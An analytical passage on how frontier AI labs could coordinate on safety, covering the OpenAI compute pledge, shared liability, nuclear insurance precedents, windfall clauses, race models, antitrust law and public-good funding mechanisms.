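Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), published in Fortune, reported that the team never received the full amount, citing about six unnamed people familiar with its work. They said the team's compute came through an ordinary budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and that managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute in the final year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

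According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team received about 1% to 2% of the compute, on the oldest hardware. Both accounts rely on people inside or close to the company. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, partly supported these accounts under his own name when he resigned, writing that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The evidence is fairly strong that the team got far less than it expected, but it is harder to prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise was vague and still had three years to run when the company closed the team.

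Outsiders could not settle the matter because the announcement gave no total for the compute OpenAI had secured, no yearly schedule and no list of work that would count, and it named no one to check compliance. Former employees who knew the numbers had reason to keep quiet, since OpenAI's exit agreements at the time put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company. Sam Altman said the company had never enforced that term and would change it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a wider lack of openness at frontier labs, which makes it hard to verify their safety claims or decide who should pay when something goes wrong.

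The external audits that companies accepted under the White House Accord in 2026 could fill part of this gap. An auditor with access to a lab's computing cluster records could add up the hours each team used and compare them with the total. An evaluator stationed inside the lab could also see whether product work kept getting priority over the safety team's jobs, and whether the lab finished its tests before a release. These checks would have been enough to test a clearly worded version of OpenAI's pledge.

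But the Accord does not set a minimum safety share or define safety spending, so an auditor would have nothing to compare those hours with. To check that work labelled as safety research really was safety research, an auditor could pick projects at random and ask what decisions their results had changed. As with borrowed chips, it would still be hard to tell what the lab would have done without the rule.

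### Making rivals pay for a disaster

Liability avoids the need to define safety spending, because it charges a developer for harm that has happened. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, would apply strict liability to catastrophes caused by frontier models, so victims wouldn't have to prove the developer was careless. But a company cannot pay more than it has. If the hypothetical lab C can pay $20 billion, a $100 billion disaster would cost its owners no more than a $20 billion one, so C has no more financial reason to prevent the larger disaster than the smaller one.

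In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which the other frontier developers cover the remaining liability. Each would pay in proportion to its riskiness, estimated from inputs such as its compute and AI revenue. Friedman expects developers to respond by monitoring each other, setting up mutual insurance and sharing tools that make models safer.

Suppose C has a 1% chance each year of causing the $100 billion disaster, and A's riskiness score is twice B's. If the disaster happened, A would owe $53 billion of the missing $80 billion, and B would owe $27 billion. If A gives C a testing tool that halves the chance of disaster, A's expected cost falls by $267 million a year and B's by $133 million. Without shared liability, A would have little financial reason to help a competitor this way.

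Monitoring is a public good, so developers can free-ride on it. If halving C's risk costs $200 million a year, A gains by paying for all of it, and B benefits without paying. If it costs $300 million, neither will pay alone, although halving the risk would save them $400 million in total. With ten equally risky developers sharing the missing $80 billion, each would save only $40 million. Monitoring would also show the labs how far ahead or behind they were, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge increased the danger. A might also use its right to inspect C to slow down a competitor.

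The scheme does little to make C itself more careful. C's own loss is still limited to $20 billion, and it could fall, because Friedman allows the shared payments to begin at a fixed threshold instead of at the firm's ability to pay. With a $10 billion threshold, C's expected loss would drop from $200 million a year to $100 million. The formula for dividing the bill may not reward caution either, because compute and revenue mostly measure size. Two labs of equal size would owe the same even if only one tested its models properly.

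Friedman modelled the proposal on American insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the claims of one that has failed. *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking* (1997), by Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith, found that insurers owned by shareholders held riskier investments after states introduced such funds. Even if insurers watched each other, this did not cancel out the temptation to take more risk. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a guaranty fund gives policyholders less reason to avoid a financially weak insurer, whereas most victims of an AI disaster would never have chosen the developer that harmed them.

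### The nuclear industry's shared bill

American nuclear operators already share liability on a large scale. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors contribute to the excess through payments called retrospective premiums, because they fall due only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these sums:

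| Part of the scheme | Amount |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for each site | $500 million |
| Maximum retrospective premium for each reactor | $158 million |
| Most that one reactor can owe in a year | $24.7 million |
| Total available for one accident | $15.5 billion |
| Total with a 5% surcharge on the premiums | $16.3 billion |

The yearly limit protects owners from being ruined by someone else's accident. In the three-lab example, A and B would each owe almost 90% of a year's revenue for C's disaster, so paying at once might bankrupt them. A reactor's owner could spread the full $158 million over more than six years, though victims might then wait longer for their money.

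No accident has ever reached the second layer. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Because owners have never had to pay a retrospective premium, we can't tell from the scheme's record how willingly they would.

The premiums probably give owners little reason to monitor each other. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident large enough to require the full $158 million from every reactor, and that each reactor is equally likely to cause it. The expected cost to each reactor is $158,000 a year. An owner that halved the danger at one other reactor would save about $830 a year for each reactor it owned. Three AI labs sharing a much larger loss would have far more at stake in each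 other's behaviour.

Nuclear operators monitor each other, but mainly for reasons other than shared liability. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that they feared another accident anywhere would turn regulators and the public against them all. Congress had added the retrospective premiums in 1975, so shared liability alone had not produced this system.

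A mutual insurer can also solve the problem of who pays for monitoring, because every member contributes through its premiums. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, owned by nuclear plant operators, covers damage to their own plants, which the Price–Anderson Act does not. The credit rating agency AM Best reports that the insurer's engineers work with members to prevent losses. After a very large loss, the insurer could charge members ten times their yearly premium, though it has never done so.

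Price–Anderson also limits what the industry must pay in total. The Congressional Research Service notes that damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which three reactors released radiation, have exceeded $90 billion according to media reports. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would decide whether to pay more. Critics call this a subsidy, because reactor owners don't bear the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that it gives victims a more certain source of money than ordinary lawsuits would. If an AI pool had a similar cap, its members would have no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap, which may be most of the damage in a disaster.

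Exempting small members from payments creates another problem. Reactors below 100 megawatts do not pay retrospective premiums, so a proposed plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would owe nothing for an accident elsewhere, while a single 100-megawatt reactor could owe the full $158 million. Murray (2019) cites a study for the American Nuclear Society, which concluded that advanced small reactors should not have to pay for accidents at large plants. Lab C could make the same argument about A. But if C no longer pays for disasters at A and B while they still cover C's, it has their financial backing but no financial reason to help make either of them safer.

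## Why developers join, stay out or leave

An exemption may keep a small lab in a scheme, but a lab of any size can stay out if it expects the others to go ahead without it. The number of labs that join therefore depends on what the members would do if one left.

### Three in, three out

Suppose six equal labs can now pay into the safety fund. Each can pay $100 million or nothing, and each dollar in the fund is still worth 40 cents to every lab. The labs that join decide together and pay only if paying leaves them better off as a group. Two members would together get back 80 cents on each dollar, so they pay nothing, while three would get back $1.20, so they pay.

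| Labs in the fund | Each member gains | Each outsider gains | A member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $20 million | $120 million | 0 |
| 4 | $60 million | $160 million | $120 million |
| 5 | $100 million | $200 million | $160 million |
| 6 | $140 million | No outsiders | $200 million |

In a fund with three members, none would leave, because the other two would then stop paying and the leaver would get nothing. A fourth member would gain by leaving, because the other three would keep paying. The fund therefore settles at three members. Together the six labs gain $420 million, half of what they would gain if all six paid, and $360 million of that goes to the three that pay nothing.

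Scott Barrett applied this test to environmental treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). No court can hold a sovereign state to a treaty it wants to leave, so he looked for groups that no member would want to leave and no outsider would want to join. In his models, many countries sign only when cooperation adds little to what they would have done anyway. Likewise, if each dollar in the fund were worth only 18 cents to each lab, all six would join, since any exit would end the fund, but each would gain just $8 million.

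Negotiators often try to avoid this with a minimum-participation clause, which delays a treaty's obligations until enough countries have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controls. If the safety fund required all six labs to take part, each would join, because it would gain $140 million by joining and nothing by staying out. But if one lab stayed out, the other five would still gain $100 million each by dropping the requirement and going ahead. A lab that expects them to do so can wait and collect $200 million.

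The Kyoto Protocol on climate change shows two other weaknesses. It could take effect only after ratification by industrialised countries that had produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States refused, the remaining countries could not reach 55% without Russia, which ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to back its entry into the World Trade Organization. A lab whose signature would complete a pool could bargain in the same way. The 55% requirement also applied only to the start of the treaty, so when Canada later withdrew, the others carried on.

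### A pledge that binds only if everyone signs

Bova and colleagues include the same condition in their windfall clause. The winner owes its pledged share only if every competitor has signed, which makes the clause an assurance contract. A firm deciding whether to sign therefore only has to consider whether it would rather have every firm in the clause or none.

If the firms sign before they know who is ahead and pledge the whole prize, the race is completely safe. Each firm's payoff is then 1 − e_wc, where e_wc is its dislike of the donation. In the base case, with two firms and an enmity of 0.5, a firm without the clause faces a 23% chance of disaster and an average payoff of 0.58. A firm therefore signs if e_wc is no higher than about 0.4.

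Firms are more willing to sign when the race is more dangerous, because they have less to lose. The table applies the formula of Bova and colleagues to the base case and three harsher cases.

| Race | Chance of disaster without the clause | Average payoff without the clause | Highest e_wc at which firms sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 23% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Capabilities closer together (0 to 1 instead of 0 to 2) | 42% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
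| Five firms instead of two | 45% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Enmity of 1 instead of 0.5 | 42% | 0.29 | 0.71 |

With five firms, the limit is higher than the enmity of 0.5. A firm would sign even if it would rather see a rival keep the prize than see it donated, because the clause removes a 45% chance that nobody gets anything. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against trying to win signatures by making the race more dangerous, because the added danger would remain if the negotiations failed.

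The requirement that every firm sign also becomes harder to meet as the number of firms grows. If each firm has a 90% chance of signing, independently of the others, all of them sign 81% of the time when there are two firms and 59% when there are five.

### Signing after a leader has emerged

Firms could instead wait until they know each other's capabilities. A firm leading by 0.2 would still want a clause then, since in the earlier example a pledge of 71% raised its payoff from 0.40 to 0.71. But a firm leading by at least 0.5 in the base case can already be fully safe and still win. It has no reason to join, because any pledge would only cost it money.

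One advantage of waiting is that the firms can choose a pledge no larger than the race requires. A leader that is 0.4 ahead has a payoff of 0.80 without a clause. With an e_wc of 0.4, a full pledge would cut this to 0.60, but a 29% pledge would make the race safe and raise the leader's payoff to 0.88. Bova and colleagues conclude that late clauses are usually easier to negotiate. They also conclude that early pledges are credible, because firms would rarely want to drop the clause after learning their positions, though a leader might want to weaken it.

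Bova and colleagues overstate how well their equations support this second conclusion. In the base case with an e_wc of 0.4, both firms would sign a full pledge in advance. Once the capabilities are known, the leader prefers that pledge to no clause only if its lead is below 0.3, which happens in about 28% of races. In another 16%, it would accept a weaker pledge but would rather have no clause than the full one. In the remaining 56%, it is already safe and wants no clause. Bova and colleagues instead average the highest e_wc at which the leader would accept some late clause. That average counts a leader who is already safe as having a limit of 0.5, although the only pledge it would accept is zero.

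The runner-up always prefers to keep the full pledge in this case, so only the leader would want to leave. The leader's gain from leaving depends on whether its rival stays bound. The table uses a full pledge, a lead of 0.2 and an e_wc of 0.4. Its last row is an inference from the model's equations, not a result in the paper.

| Who is bound by the pledge | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Runner-up's payoff |
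|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Both firms | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Only the runner-up | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If only the runner-up is bound, it has little reason to overtake, because it would have to give away anything it won. The leader can take every precaution, win and keep the whole prize, so this leader would stay out without the rule that everyone must sign. With the rule, it signs, because refusing would cancel the runner-up's pledge and leave the leader with 0.40.

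But the runner-up would not want to carry out that threat. Once the leader has refused, the runner-up gets 0.50 by keeping its pledge and 0.20 by cancelling it. It is in the same position as the five labs that would rather go ahead without the sixth. An early clause needs a court or some other authority to enforce it, because in most of these races self-interest would not make the leader comply.

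### Unequal labs, newcomers and foreign rivals

Equal dues can drive out a small lab and then everyone else. In the first safety-fund example, a dollar of research was worth 90 cents to lab A, 45 cents to B and 15 cents to C. If each had to pay $100 million, the research would be worth only $45 million to C, so C would refuse. Without C, the research would be worth only $90 million to B, so B would refuse too, and A would not pay alone. A could save the fund by paying $60 million of C's dues. After dues, C would then gain $5 million, B $35 million and A $110 million.

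Newcomers are harder to bring in, because a contract among today's labs does not bind a company founded next year. If the arrival of an unsigned competitor ended the agreement, a signatory that wanted to escape could help one reach the frontier, for example by selling it a model. If the agreement continued, the newcomer could race while the signatories held back. The labs could instead require signatures only from labs that together hold, say, 90% of frontier compute. The agreement would then survive one small lab's refusal, but every small lab would have a reason to be the one that refuses.

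A foreign rival can cause the same problem, and domestic courts may be unable to make it pay even if it signs a windfall clause. Bova and colleagues leave to future research how such a clause could work across borders and include competitors that are not firms.

### What one lab loses by slowing down alone

A lab might slow down first and hope that others follow. In Gan's race model, a lab that slows to the coordinated level on its own achieves only about 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. A milder unilateral cut, from a research share of 50% to 10%, achieves 30% of what a common rule at 10% would.

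Gan does not report how much this lowers the lab's expected payoff, but the paper's payoff formula gives an estimate. The table sets each lab's expected payoff at 1 when all three race.

| What the three labs do | Payoff of the lab that acts alone | Payoff of each other lab | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All race | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| One slows to the coordinated level | 0.8 | 2.1 | 57% |
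| All follow a common rule | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6% |
| Two follow the rule and one returns to 50% research | 4.7 | 1.1 | 39% |

A lab that slows down alone finishes the takeoff period about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%. Its expected payoff falls by a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. If every lab followed the same speed rule, each one's payoff would more than triple. But a lab that broke the rule while the others kept it would do better still, so Gan expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail.

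Rivals may even respond to a little restraint by speeding up. Suppose N labs are racing almost equally and each keeps some stake whether it wins or loses. Rivals then respond to restraint by slowing down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times that stake, and by speeding up if it is less. The threshold is 3 with three labs, exactly the value Gan assumes, and 8 with four. These payoffs depend on all the illustrative inputs of Gan's model, so their order is more informative than their size.

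### Paying the laggard in knowledge

A leader could also give the laggard a reason not to race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, examines such a bargain in a formal model of two states developing AI. In each period, a state decides whether to do research, which may produce a discovery or cause an accident that harms both states. Enough discoveries lead to a transformative system, which brings a large benefit to the state that gets it first and a loss to the other. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries are needed.

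Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, the leader is certain to finish first, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one is experimenting. If either breaks the deal, they race from then on.

Cash would work less well than shared knowledge. Once the leader was far enough ahead that it no longer needed to buy off the laggard, it would stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would not agree to drop out. A single large payment would also fail, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to restart the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to share.

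How far the laggard is behind can decide whether the bargain works. If ordinary AI advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, with or without a deal. If they are worth more and the final stakes are high, the laggard keeps researching however far behind it is, and the leader will share only with a laggard that might catch up. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the bargain holds only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather race, and if the gap is three or more, the leader would rather keep its discoveries.

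Stafford and Trager's real-world comparison is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Of about 40 countries that could develop nuclear weapons, only nine have them. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that military alliances also helped keep this number low, and that some critics think the civilian assistance spread weapons technology.

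Unlike states, firms can make contracts that courts can enforce, so one lab could in principle pay another to stop and sue if it continued. But two competitors that signed such a contract would be dividing a market, which American law treats as one of the most serious antitrust offences.

### Whether the winner could refuse to pay

Courts may be less able to enforce a windfall clause against a firm that has just won the AI race. Jan Leike, who later led OpenAI's Superalignment team, objected that such a firm might use its enormous profits and very capable AI to defeat anyone who tried to collect. Cullen O'Keefe, the proposal's lead author, doubted that the firm's advantage would be so large, because an AI that could produce such profits would probably also make governments and other companies much richer, and they could afford to fight back.

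O'Keefe also suggested ways to strengthen the recipients' position. The clause should name one recipient or a few, because millions of separate beneficiaries would struggle to organise a lawsuit. The developer should have to pay the legal costs of anyone who enforces the clause. The clause could also require the developer to keep proper accounts and restrict where it may be based, as lenders already do with borrowers. O'Keefe preferred to turn the obligation into a security, a financial asset that investors can buy and sell, which would probably make it easier to enforce. These measures would not help if the winning developer could ignore courts altogether.

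Ordinary contract law has gaps too. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis from a project its author shelved in 2023, finds that the usual damages for breach of contract would probably not compensate the party that was due the money, and that in many situations a court could not order the developer to keep its promise. For example, the developer might move its most valuable AI system to another company in the same group. A general duty to act in good faith could forbid this, but English courts have been hostile to such duties and often read them narrowly.

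The analysis recommends that the contract state its purpose and ban specific evasions. For example, the contract could require a day's notice before the developer exchanges intellectual property for shares, which would give the other party time to seek an injunction. The analysis also advises developers to choose another country's law. It finds little risk that directors would breach their duties to the company by signing, because the goodwill and talented staff that signing might attract could justify a small chance of a huge payment.

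Competition law could also release the winner from its pledge. If regulators decided that the industry's adoption of the clause was an anticompetitive practice, English courts would treat every such agreement as void. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, which could be $500 billion or more for the firm in the windfall proposal that earns $5 trillion and owes $488 billion. But the firm would pay the fine only once, while it would owe a similar sum under the clause in every year of such profits. A winner might therefore have little reason to defend its pledge in court, unless its directors feared criminal penalties.

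*England & Wales & Windfalls* considers such a ruling unlikely, but still advises signatories not to publicise their pledges or urge rivals to sign. That advice conflicts with an assurance contract, which takes effect only if all rivals sign and can show each other that they have.

### Which agreements look like a cartel

American law poses the same problem for other kinds of pool. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, restrict output or divide markets as illegal "per se", regardless of any benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against their harms.

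The table applies these categories to several schemes. The rows on profit pools and on compensating a rival with technology are inferences that go beyond Felstead's analysis.

| What the labs agree to do | What it resembles | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety tests, incident reports or compute for safety work | Joint research | Rule of reason |
| Keep prices up to pay for safety | Price fixing | Illegal per se |
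| Pause development when a model fails a test | Output restriction | Serious risk of per se illegality |
| Give a laggard technology if it stays out of the race | Market division | Serious risk of per se illegality |
| Split the winner's profits | Profit pooling | Unsettled |
| Obey a law that limits speed | Compliance with the law | No violation |

The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. A lab that stops on its own has made no agreement and breaks no law. Labs that contract to stop whenever one of them finds a dangerous capability risk per se condemnation. Felstead thinks they would have a somewhat better case if each signed separately with the same independent auditor, who applied fixed tests and told all of them when to pause. A judge might still see this as an output restriction, because one lab's failed test would halt the others.

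Two older cases suggest how courts might treat a profit pool. In *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court condemned an arrangement under which the two daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, set prices jointly and pooled their profits in a fixed ratio. The court objected that pooling weakened each paper's incentive to compete, the same effect by which a pool would slow an AI race. But in 2011 a federal appeals court declined to condemn a revenue-sharing deal among Californian supermarket chains without a fuller inquiry. The chains had agreed that, during a strike, any chain that gained revenue at the others' expense would pay them 15% of the excess. A permanent pool of all the leading labs would be harder to defend, because the supermarket deal was temporary and the chains still faced other competitors.

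Joint research has clearer antitrust protection. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which guarantees that courts will judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason and limits successful plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of the usual three times that amount. Congress passed the first version in 1984, three years before the chipmakers founded SEMATECH. A joint safety fund or a pool of compute for safety research could probably qualify, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes that Congress extend it to temporary pauses that respond to a specific danger.

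Labs can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. They have had no general guidance since December 2024, when the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *The "Safety" Cartel*, a 2026 newsletter article, reports that officials asked for comments on new guidelines that February but had not issued any guidelines after the comment period closed in May.

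### The 2026 request for a waiver

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for an antitrust exemption. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) says the exemption would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development. OpenAI had already been in talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said these talks needed no exemption, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The two positions are compatible if the talks were about safety measures and not the pace of development, as they appear to have been.

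Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had already agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026), the alleged harm falls on paying subscribers. The plaintiffs have to show an agreement, and executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily made one. Even if the case is weak, the risk of being sued for discussing a common rule may keep some labs from joining one.

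Competitors and officials also suspected the labs' motives. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who has called the leading labs' cooperation a cartel, said Amodei's request should raise red flags, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026). Gomez accepted that the risks were real but wanted the public and governments to lead the response. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, made a similar charge in Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026). The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

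Cohere has a commercial interest in this argument, but a cartel that only limited its own members' output would normally help a smaller rival, which could win the customers the members turned away. Gomez's objection is stronger if the large labs also write standards that Cohere must meet. *The “Safety” Cartel* similarly argues that a company that helps set a testing threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. The article also discusses Project Glasswing, an Anthropic-led group whose members use a powerful unreleased model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Exclusive access gives companies a reason to join, but critics regard it as a possible restraint of trade.

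Supporters of cooperation can reply that the law already distinguishes shared testing from price fixing, and that a narrow exemption could do the same for a pause. Gan's model supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices, but it contains no prices, so it cannot show that an exemption would leave customers unharmed. Lawyers had not settled the question by November 17, 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection.

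Congress was considering a much narrower proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff to exempt the sharing of information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, reports that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. As described, it would protect labs that warn each other of a danger, but not labs that agree to slow down or to share the winner's profits.

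## Designs that reduce the distortion

Labs in a pool will still adjust to its formula by holding down revenue, splitting up or contributing less than they could. A better formula removes some of these incentives but usually creates a new problem.

### Smoother rates

Notches are the easiest problem to fix. The pool could charge 5% only on revenue above $10 billion, instead of 5% of all revenue once a lab reaches that amount. Or it could phase the charge in, taking 10% of revenue between $10 billion and $20 billion and 5% of anything beyond. Under the phase-in, a lab with $20 billion in revenue would owe $1 billion, or 5% of its total revenue.

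| | Notch | Bracket | Phase-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's change in profit if it grows from just under $10 billion to $10.5 billion | −$325 million | +$175 million | +$150 million |
| C's change in profit if it grows to $12 billion | +$200 million | +$700 million | +$600 million |
| B's yearly payment | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| A's yearly payment | $3 billion | $2.5 billion | $3 billion |

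The bracket gives C the best reason to grow, but the pool collects $500 million less from each of the larger labs. The phase-in recovers that money by doubling the marginal rate between $10 billion and $20 billion. A lab that earns less than 10 cents of profit per dollar of sales would still have no reason to grow through that range.

A continuous curve also removes the jump in the marginal rate. Under the schedule of 0%, 5% and 20%, A owes $4 billion. Suppose the marginal rate instead starts at zero at $10 billion and rises by 0.32 percentage points with each further billion. A still owes $4 billion, but its marginal rate is 16% instead of 20%, and labs have no special reason to stop growing at any particular point on the curve. However, splitting A into two equal firms now saves $2.7 billion a year instead of $2 billion, because the curve charges middle-sized firms less.

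### Averaging years and grouping firms

Averaging the base over several years removes the extra charge on uneven revenue. If A earns $60 billion one year and $40 billion the next, it owes $4 billion in total on a base equal to the two-year average, so it saves nothing by delaying sales. With averaging, a lab that alternates between zero and $60 billion pays the same $1 billion a year as a lab with a steady $30 billion.

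However, an average lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing lab. If a lab's revenue triples each year to reach $60 billion, its three-year average is only $28.9 billion, and it owes $940 million instead of $4 billion. A lab that wins the race would pay least relative to its size just as it pulled ahead. A shrinking lab would owe too much for its current size. If A's revenue fell to $10 billion after two years at $60 billion, it would owe $1.7 billion, a sixth of that year's revenue.

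William Vickrey proposed a remedy for income tax in *Averaging of Income for Income-Tax Purposes* (1939). Each year, the tax authority works out what a taxpayer would have owed if all its income so far had arrived evenly, then subtracts what the taxpayer has already paid. Without the interest that Vickrey included, the fast-growing lab would pay $2.5 billion in its third year. The shrinking lab would get $3 billion back, so the pool would have to hold large reserves instead of spending its money as it came in.

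Grouping rules can keep a firm from lowering its payment by splitting up. If the pool adds up the revenue of all firms under common control, A owes $4 billion whether it stays whole, divides into two subsidiaries or books sales through an affiliate. But the rule has to define control, and a simple definition creates another notch. Suppose A has $50 billion in sales of its own and owns part of an affiliate with $10 billion in sales. If control means owning more than half, raising A's stake from 49% to 51% increases the total payment from $2 billion to $4 billion.

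Counting the affiliate's revenue in proportion to A's stake would raise the payment only from $2.98 billion to $3.02 billion. But A would then pay for sales it may have no power over. For example, Google's base would include 13.7% of Anthropic's revenue, although Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. No grouping rule removes the extra charge on mergers.

Only a flat rate from the first dollar raises the same total no matter how firms divide their sales between companies and years. At 5%, it would raise $5 billion from the three labs, the same as the brackets. A's marginal rate would fall from 20% to 5%, so A could offer the tutoring service that the brackets made unprofitable. But C would owe $500 million instead of nothing and might refuse to join. The levy would also take only 12.5% of the profit from winning the race, compared with 35% to 50% under the brackets.

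### Paying labs that give more than the others

In 1996, the economist Josef Falkinger proposed a way to stop free-riding in a voluntary fund, which a smoother schedule doesn't do. Each member chooses how much to give. If it gives more than the average of the other members, it receives β times the difference, and if it gives less, it pays that amount.

These side payments sum to zero whatever the labs contribute, so the scheme is budget-balanced. With three labs, A's own formula adds its contribution in full, and B's and C's formulas each subtract half of it, so the three terms cancel. The same is true of B's and C's contributions.

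In the earlier example, each dollar in the fund was worth 40 cents to every lab, so a contributor lost 60 cents on each dollar it gave. With β = 0.6, the side payments return those 60 cents. The table shows the results when each contributor gives $100 million.

| Who contributes | Side payments to A, B and C ($ million) | Final gains of A, B and C ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | +20, +20, +20 |
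| A and B | +30, +30, −60 | +10, +10, +20 |
| A alone | +60, −30, −30 | 0, +10, +10 |
| Nobody | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Without the side payments, C gained $80 million by letting A and B pay. Now it gains $20 million whether it contributes or not. If β is above 0.6, each lab gains more by contributing than by holding back. At a β of two-thirds, each lab gains almost 7 cents on every dollar it contributes.

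Choosing β is harder when labs value the research differently. Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2004) point out in *Relative performance of two simple incentive mechanisms in a public good experiment* that the organiser of a linear game like this one has to know what the members value. If a dollar of research returns 90 cents to A, 45 to B and 15 to C, C gives only if β is above 0.85. But a β that high would also lead labs to pay for a project that returned 16 cents on the dollar to each of them, or 48 cents in total.

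The formula also favours large labs. If each lab gives 1% of its revenue, A contributes $600 million, B $300 million and C $100 million. At β = 0.6, A then receives $240 million in side payments, $210 million from C and $30 million from B, even though all three gave the same share of their revenue.

### Tests of Falkinger's mechanism

The evidence that people respond to the mechanism comes from laboratory experiments. *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods* (Falkinger, Fehr and Gächter, 2000) reports that it produced large and immediate gains in efficiency in many settings, and that the Nash equilibrium predicted players' behaviour rather well. In one version that Bracht and colleagues describe, groups of four played with β at two-thirds, and theory predicted that each player's contribution would rise from 10 points to 30.

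Bracht and colleagues ran an experiment with pairs of players. Each player divided 50 points between a shared account, which paid each of them one point for every point in it, and a private account with diminishing returns. Two self-interested players would put a total of 20 points into the shared account, but 40 would maximize their combined earnings. The pairs played 20 rounds without a mechanism and another 20 with one.

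The experiment also tested a gentler alternative, in which players could choose to offer subsidies for each other's contributions before deciding how much to give. The figures in the table are points given by a pair.

| Mechanism | Predicted | Last five rounds without it | First five rounds with it | Last five rounds with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falkinger's, β = 1/3 | 30 | 25.1 | 38.4 | 29.0 |
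| Falkinger's, β = 9/19 | 38 | 23.0 | 52.2 | 39.0 |
| Mutual subsidies | 40 | 24.4 | 37.1 | 31.7 |

With β at 9/19, players ended close to both the prediction and the best total. The experimenters kept β just below one half because, in theory, a value of exactly one half allows many different equilibria. The mutual subsidies raised contributions by less than theory predicted, perhaps because players found them harder to understand.

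Some of the jump in contributions when the mechanism was introduced may reflect a fresh start, because every pair played without it first, and contributions had also started high in that part of the experiment, at about 36 points. With the higher β, pairs also gave more than the best total for the first 15 rounds, so the mechanism initially led them to spend too much on the shared account.

Players also could not leave the game, whereas a lab can refuse to join. Falkinger's payments would make members contribute, but they would not apply to labs that stayed out. If labs could contribute work instead of cash, the payments would also make false reporting more profitable, because rivals would pay a lab up to 60 cents for each dollar of safety work it falsely claimed.

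### Sweden's refunded charge

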